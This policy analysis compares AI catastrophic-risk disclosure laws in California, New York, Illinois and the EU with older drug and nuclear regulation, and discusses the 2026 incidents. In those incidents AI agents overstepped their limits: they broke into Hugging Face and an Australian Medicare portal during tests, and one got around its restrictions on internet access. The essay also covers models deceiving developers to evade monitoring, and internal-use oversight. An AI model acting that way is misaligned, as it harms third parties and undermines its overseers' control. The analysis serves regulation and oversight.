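Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after a fixed time unless Congress renews them, and that agencies be allowed to grant exemptions and run small experiments. Whether automatic expiry is wise depends largely on whether Coffee is right about politics in quiet times. A drug law due to expire in 1943 would have needed a new majority six years after the elixir deaths, when parents had stopped writing to the president and drug makers still had lobbyists in Washington. A compulsory review that left the law in force would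 carry less risk, but Congress could more easily ignore the findings.

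## AI disclosure laws passed before a catastrophe

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws requiring the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union had adopted similar requirements in 2024. AI had not caused a mass-casualty event when any of these laws passed, so they look like exceptions to the claim that disclosure laws follow disasters. They require much less than the laws on drugs and reactors, which may help explain why they passed.

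### Which models and risks the laws cover

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same computing and revenue thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

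The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

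The older disasters show how high this threshold is. The more than 100 sulfanilamide deaths would meet it, but the 22 anthrax victims and the 17 American thalidomide births would not on casualties alone. The 1929 crash would not count because the state laws exclude falls in share value from property damage.

### What developers must disclose, and when

| Law | Before or at release | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | In force |
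|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Notice to the European Commission, and a safety report from developers who signed the Code | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Public report on the model | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Statement identifying the developer, and public report on the model | 72 hours | January 2027 |
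| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York | 72 hours | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. Developers plan their computing power well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission learns from the notice that the model exists, but learns little about whether it is dangerous.

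The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, and it requires fuller disclosure from those who sign. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the report describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. But under Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

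Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the state laws instead require developers to publish much of the information. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which it involved outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the deletions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. It must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. The developer is legally bound to follow this framework but can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

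None of the three states imposes a waiting period. A developer has to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, whereas the Securities Act gave officials twenty days to read a filing first, and the 1938 drug law gave them sixty. The state laws also don't let officials block a release because the report is alarming. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It could enforce the EU's rules for new models only from 2026, a year after they took effect, and for existing models only from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

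New York and Illinois have one requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This duty begins before training, earlier than almost any duty in the older laws, but the statement contains only the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large.

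### Incidents, audits and penalties

The reporting deadlines are short, but the state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers don't have to report most other near misses to the state. A similar definition would not have covered the stuck valve at the Davis-Besse reactor in 1977.

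Employees who report dangers may fill some of the gap. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. New York's final law left out this protection and a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict reading to its premises and forbid notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's copy may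 also be redacted, whereas the FDA sees a drug company's whole file.

The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Under the Securities Act, accountants similarly certify a company's figures without saying whether its shares are worth buying.

The maximum penalty for a developer is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements, but the New York and Illinois AI laws expressly do not create a private right to sue.

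### Models that developers use themselves

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in February, lets its own staff use it from March and starts selling it in September. In all three states the public report is due in September. Between March and September, the model may have been writing much of the company's software or helping to design the next model.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect developers to use the most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper explain why this might be riskier than a public release. Staff sometimes use versions trained to comply with any request. A company can also let an internal system read its private code, change experimental software and start training runs, none of which it would allow a customer's chatbot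 to do.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover more than public release. California, New York and Illinois define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use, and they regulate internal use separately. A developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York and Illinois must agree to any change.

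The public cannot see these summaries. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their internal risk assessments, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Secrecy is easier to defend for internal systems than for products, since a description of an unreleased model's weaknesses would help anyone trying to steal or misuse it. But it also means that the summaries are useful only if the state emergency office that receives them can understand them.

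The phrase "any assessment" creates a further weakness, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The 1938 drug law closed a similar gap by requiring the government to refuse inadequately tested drugs, but the state laws give no official the power to refuse internal use of an AI model. The framework only partly makes up for this, because a developer must carry out the assessments it promises but decides how many to promise.

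Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the coverage of internal systems, including unclear scope and timing. Frameworks must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither California nor New York defines the word. The timing gap arises because a company might assess a system in January and then adjust it every day in February. By March the system could be far more capable, even if no single change was large enough to meet the company's own test for a new disclosure. A quarterly summary would eventually cover these changes, but without the data behind it.

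Under these laws, regulators still cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist. Users, journalists and competitors notice faults in a product on sale, but they have no access to a system that stays inside the company. New York's register identifies developers but not the models they run. Kwon and Casper found no independent check on the summaries in either state. Illinois's later law adds a partial check, since its auditor can see whether a developer kept its promises about internal use. However, the auditor reports only once a year, and the systems may change daily.

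Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act covers only models placed on the EU market, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act reaches further, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. On this reading, a company using a model to run its business in Europe would be covered, although they acknowledge that key boundaries are untested.

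They also write that the AI Office would mainly receive a developer's general safety framework for systems that stay internal, because the Code requires the detailed Model Report when a developer places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their broader reading, under which an internal model could count as placed on the market and would presumably need a report too. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer has a reasonable argument for not sending a Model Report for an internal model.

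Kwon and Casper suggest closing the gaps by starting the duties when a system does consequential work that the company relies on, or when the company has used a set amount of computing power to run it. The first test is meant to track the real risk but depends on what the company reports. The second is easier to verify but may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers share a safety document with selected government agencies before internal use begins. This resembles the notice that drug companies must send the FDA before testing a new drug on people.

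### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Opponents called its mandates heavy-handed, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

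In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's strictness probably mattered more to him than this objection, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The main change was that SB 53 left out the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits.

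After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. It drew on the history of the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. Early design choices left the internet with security weaknesses that were hard to correct later. Tobacco and oil companies had evidence of their products' harm long before the public could see it. The report therefore favoured transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which appear in SB 53 in some form.

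Tobacco and oil companies withheld what they knew, but their cases are weaker support for requiring disclosure before sale. Cigarettes had been on the market for decades before companies had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, so a report filed at launch would have contained little about the risk. This history better supports a continuing duty to disclose, like SB 53's quarterly summaries, than a report on the day of release.

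SB 53 passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7. Its preamble refers to "concern" about what advanced systems could do, the experts' report and testimony at hearings, but names no past incident. By contrast, the Secretary of Agriculture's 1937 report to Congress included a count of deaths.

### Why developers accepted the laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois law, according to The Korea Times (2026). It is less rare than the newspaper suggests for companies to side with the legislators regulating them. Airlines wanted federal safety standards in 1926, and food companies accepted compulsory testing in 1958.

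The developers had similar reasons. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some disclosed too little. The law accepts the model cards they were already issuing (documents that describe a new model and its tests) if these contain the required information. It therefore added little work for careful developers and held less careful competitors to the same requirements. The developers had also seen from SB 1047 that a legislature might pass something harsher. British embryologists campaigned for regulation after a similar threat of harsher legislation in 1985, though it is hard to know how much SB 1047 influenced AI companies.

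New York legislators passed a stricter RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and the amendments brought the Act into line with SB 53. She signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

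The bans failed in both states, which suggests that without a disaster, legislators can pass disclosure requirements but struggle to pass anything like an approval requirement. Illinois is a partial exception because its law restored the audits that California and New York had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as otherwise modelled substantially on the other two. It passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. The two earlier laws had already made the basic duties familiar, so the bill's supporters had to argue only for the audits. Even so, the law did not give the state power to refuse a release.

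The state laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. All three states prepared for federal rules by letting developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires equivalent audits.

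The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, over objections from France, Germany and Italy, which preferred self-regulation. The release was sudden and widely noticed, like a focusing event, but it was the launch of a successful product, not an accident. The first aim in the safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is to improve the functioning of the internal market, which was also a motive for the 1990 directive on genetically modified organisms.

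### Whether the laws are exceptions

All four laws are exceptions in the strict sense. General-purpose AI had not caused mass harm in the United States or the EU in the ten years before any of them, and all three governors had signed before the AI hacking incidents of July 2026 became public. The EU Act as a whole is less clearly an exception because of the Dutch benefits scandal, in which tax officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. That could count as mass harm from AI, but the algorithm was not a general-purpose model, and the duties discussed here would not have applied to it.

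None of the four is an exception in the loose sense, which counts any publicised harm. In 2023 newspapers reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company Character.AI over her son's suicide. In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, a California couple sued OpenAI over their son's suicide.

These deaths probably made politicians more willing to regulate AI, but they did not determine what SB 53 required. A single suicide falls far below its threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, and California dealt with companion chatbots in a separate law two weeks later. Lawmakers had far fewer examples of the dangers SB 53 does address. The closest case came after the law passed, in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model to do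 most of the work of breaking into several organisations. If only harm of the kind a law addresses counted, California and the EU would be exceptions in the loose sense too. New York and Illinois would be doubtful cases, although New York's legislature had passed its original bill five months before Anthropic's report.

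## The AI incidents of 2026 and the case for acting before harm

California, New York and Illinois passed their AI laws when legislators had few examples of the dangers those laws address. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside organisations' computers. No injuries came to light, so these were near misses rather than catastrophes in the strict sense. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes near misses, and what has happened since July gives some idea of how much a near miss can influence a legislature.

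### The breaches

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and explained that the breach began in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. The test used an unreleased OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's August report, the company discovered the incident on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

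On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

The Australian case became public last, though it happened before the Hugging Face breach. In June an OpenAI agent looking for information on public health spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and the Australian government disclosed it in September, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech public television report based on Reuters. OpenAI called the access unintentional and found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a reposted news article, adds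 that the agent opened private files of general Medicare data and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor.

### What followed by December 2026

By early December, neither the US Congress nor the Australian Parliament had passed a law in response to the breaches.

Australia had come closer to mandatory reporting. By 25 September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new laws might make companies report AI breaches. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After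 OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on the specialist blog Bot Mutiny. The government plans to include the duty in an AI bill next year, along with a regulator that could evaluate models and impose large penalties. It has not decided how quickly companies would have to report. It also published the review's recommendations without its findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the proposed duty fits what went wrong.

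In the United States, the breaches led to bills in Congress. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the "unprecedented" incident. Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed security standards for AI agents in September. Other bills would make developers liable for hacking by their agents. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas could become law.

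A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. The day before the hearing, a non-profit group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It sought a court order, rather than money, to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus whose plans include assessing the causes of future incidents.

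OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and Press Trust of India reported a wider pause in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models. No law required these pauses, and the companies can decide when to end them.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

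### How much the breaches explain

The breaches drew attention, but Congress also had other reasons to act. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits and incident reporting from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, grew out of a draft they released in June, before the public knew of any breach. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control. Because a resignation harms nobody, it would not count as a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it could be the "little push" that Kingdon thought a problem needs.

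The midterm elections in November are hard to interpret too. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Since the poll combined the two subjects, some of the 56% may have been thinking about the effect of data centres on their electricity bills.

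The Kill Switch Act was prompted by the Hugging Face breach and is the bill most closely tied to it, but as written it would probably not cover that breach unless a court read it generously. The bill would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days and would fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test and used an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a company's internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Even that power might not have helped, since nobody has suggested that the breach was about to become a catastrophe.

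### A comparison with 1937 and 1962

| | Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Thalidomide, 1962 | AI breaches, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | More than 100 dead, many of them children | Thousands of children, nearly all abroad | Several organisations and a government portal, with no known injuries |
| Clear cause | A laboratory identified the solvent within days | Lenz had identified the drug by November 1961 | The companies identified their own agents, but legislators disagree about the remedy |
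| Bill ready to pass | Yes, but without a duty to file | Yes, though opponents had gutted it | Several competing bills, with state laws as models |
| Official pressing for it | Walter Campbell of the FDA | Senator Kefauver, helped by Frances Kelsey's fame | Individual legislators in the United States, and the prime minister in Australia |

The most obvious difference is the lack of victims. A mother wrote to Roosevelt about her dead daughter, but the breach of a statistics portal left no bereaved relatives to write such a letter. This may matter less than it seems, because Congress acted in 1962 largely on Kelsey's story, although few of the victims were American. However, no American official in 2026 had the power to keep OpenAI from running its test, so nobody could become famous, as Kelsey had, for stopping it.

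People knew within days which company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the cause was less clear, and legislators drew different lessons from the break-in. Some wanted a shutdown power, while others wanted liability, security standards or a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). After the 1929 crash, Congress similarly spent years on short selling before it turned to disclosure. The lesson of the elixir deaths was narrower, because the company had sold a medicine made with an untested solvent.

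The two countries may have differed in 2026 because of who was pressing for a law. Albanese ordered the Australian review and announced its results himself, after a breach of his own government's website. Trump, by contrast, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 more representatives and 11 more senators. Some Republicans support restrictions, so an override is possible, but it would be much harder than passing a bill the president wants.

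It is also too early to say the breaches failed as focusing events. Only 136 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and AP's report of 4 December. The 1938 drug law took 254 days from the day the FDA heard of the deaths. At that pace an AI law would arrive on 1 April 2027, and at the pace of the Securities Act it would arrive in early 2030. So far the breaches have put AI agents on the policy agenda and led to more bills, but they have not produced a binding duty.

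### Whether to wait for evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for similar caution. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they dismiss attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions", and conclude that governments should not act on such speculative estimates. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour gathering better evidence and building resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over restricting AI early.

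Their objection to the estimates is strong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said last year that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and there is no record of past AI disasters to check that figure against. But nobody could check an estimate of one in a million either, so the lack of data is no reason to assume that the risk is small.

The main reply is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues that demanding strong evidence before making any rule can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies control much of what outsiders know. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also produce or fund much of the research on AI. The paper points out that calls for more evidence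 have delayed regulation before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and colleagues divide rules into two kinds. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what a company may do. Process rules, such as required nutrition labels, govern how it works. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of models whether or not a company releases them, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU fully met nine of these goals and the United States one. American state laws have since met several more.

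This distinction narrows the disagreement. Someone who wants better evidence before restricting AI has little reason to oppose a duty to report incidents. The remaining dispute is over whether governments should be able to stop a model before anyone has proved it dangerous. For drugs, a 1938 law settled that question by putting the burden of proof on the company, which is why Kelsey could hold back thalidomide before anyone knew that it caused birth defects. Newsom and others put the burden on the government when they ask for evidence of harm before regulating AI.

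In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the objections to process rules. They call the risk of needless paperwork practically negligible, which may be true of registration but is less obviously true of outside assessments. Companies also worry that the documents will lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded legislators that they were necessary. That is reasonable, but it will not reassure a company that expects legislators to misread its documents. Lawyers already advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because a court may later read the record. A duty to hand over existing documents would give companies more reason to be careful, so the law has to require them to write the documents in the first place.

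### Harm that stays inside a laboratory

Gathering evidence works only if somebody outside the company can see what went wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in its January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI model can endanger other people while it is still inside the company. Somebody might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might pursue unintended goals, which could happen even during training. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which governments require people to secure long before they are used.

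Eighteen months later, the Hugging Face breach showed that METR was right about the timing. The model had no customers when it harmed an outside company, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered the model.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for dangerous abilities. METR advises companies to run such tests earlier, at the latest before their staff begin using a model widely, but this can bring the danger forward unless the company can contain the model as securely as a laboratory contains a virus. METR also recommends better security and monitoring, and the 2026 breaches suggest that these need to be in place before the tests begin.

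The case for waiting for evidence looks weakest here, because a government that bases its policy on incidents of this kind is relying on what companies choose to release. Australia did not learn about the June access until September. Its deputy prime minister had met Altman earlier that month, about a week before OpenAI formally told the government. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian Parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting and acknowledged that disclosure was still voluntary.

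Resilience can also provide evidence, because victims with good defences can notice and report attacks. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But victims can report only attacks that reach them and that they notice, so they would learn nothing about an agent that sabotaged its own developer's research.

Compulsory reporting, which Casper and colleagues favour, would have shortened the delay in Australia but not removed it. OpenAI did not notice the June access until August, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up discovery. Finding incidents sooner requires someone to look for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors examine internal use as well as products, with automated monitoring and extra reviews after serious incidents. It sets out four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could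 auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically possible, so for now an auditor would still depend heavily on what the company was willing to show.

### A first disaster too large to learn from

People often learn safety from accidents. After the sulfanilamide deaths, the FDA could find the cause and recover about 97% of the elixir, and Congress could change the law before another company repeated the mistake. A policy of resilience assumes that AI accidents will also leave time to find the cause, limit the harm and change the rules. Teller's committee rejected the same assumption for reactors in the 1940s because a single mistake might endanger a whole city.

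AI models may be harder to recall than medicines. METR notes that a company can withdraw a model from public use or stop using it internally, but must still protect the finished model from theft. Inspectors could not collect a stolen copy the way they can collect a medicine from pharmacies.

A technology can have a good safety record and still be very dangerous. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each mission had carried a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would have happened about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is likewise compatible with a high risk, particularly as each new model differs from earlier ones.

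Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this argument would apply to any new technology that has not yet caused a disaster. Acting on every such fear would be very expensive. Peltzman's work on missing drugs suggests that people also lose something when a useful product never appears, and that they seldom know what they have lost. A government needs some reason to think that the risks of AI are closer to those of a reactor than to those of a bicycle.

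Near misses can supply that reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes from aviation and nuclear power the lesson that near misses are often early warnings of eventual failure, and expresses the hope that AI companies can make dramatic safety progress "without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst". The 2026 breaches are useful evidence of this kind about agents that exceed their instructions, but they reveal much less about other dangers. A breach of a statistics portal is no evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and there might be no smaller incident to warn of that danger first. Warnings also have to reach the people who need them, and the one from Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

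A company could comply with process rules by registering its model and filing every report on time, and still cause a disaster. Only a power like the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act could stop it, and the official using that power would have to recognise an "imminent catastrophic risk", relying mainly on the company's reports. Casper and colleagues' rules are therefore a necessary step towards preventing a very large first disaster, but they would not be enough without somebody who can act on what the reports contain.

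### Whether the drug and nuclear models fit AI

*Certified Safe* proposes an approval system for AI based mainly on how American regulators certify aircraft. A company would need permission before training any model above a set amount of computing power. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and on experiments to test each one. The company could release the model only if it passed. The process would start before training, so it would cover much of the danger METR describes.

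*Certified Safe* identifies five main obstacles to the plan. Companies might use a model internally without permission. Nobody has a complete list of what a safe model must be able to do or refuse to do, or reliable experiments to test each item. Computing power may be a poor way to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and the process might slow useful innovation.

AI differs from drugs most in its lack of reliable experiments. A medicine has a fixed formula and a few intended uses, and a controlled trial can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its developer may change it every week. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate assessment can become misleading within days. Drug trials also measure harm mainly to the people who take the drug, whereas the victims of the 2026 breaches had not used OpenAI's model.

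Nuclear power looks like a closer analogy to AI because its accidents threaten bystanders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many acknowledge large differences between the two. Software is harder to detect than uranium, AI develops faster, and private companies lead the field, whereas governments once controlled reactors. There is also no shared view of AI's danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. This last difference matters for the timing of regulation, because although the 1954 Atomic Energy Act came before any commercial accident, everybody involved already knew what a nuclear explosion could do to a city.

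Some researchers suggest controlling the advanced chips used to train AI, as governments control nuclear fuel. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them helps much less once a trained model has leaked.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show both what might work and what will not. The works on domestic safety rules, the most optimistic of the 43, recommend borrowing particular practices, such as incident reporting, instead of copying a whole agency. One suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Choosing those events is difficult. The Kill Switch Act's definition, for example, leaves out tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

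AI testing is immature, but that is a better argument against requiring approval than against requiring disclosure. In 1933 the drafters of the drug bill thought that licensing medicines might be scientifically impossible. Congress still required safety files in 1938, although the randomised trials now used for drug approval became standard only after 1962. The FDA could begin with rough evidence because an animal test or a list of ingredients was enough to catch a poison like diethylene glycol. AI regulators could also begin with rough evidence, such as reports of what agents did in tests. But if they had to approve each model before anyone trusted the tests, they would be guessing, and could release a dangerous model or hold back a useful one.
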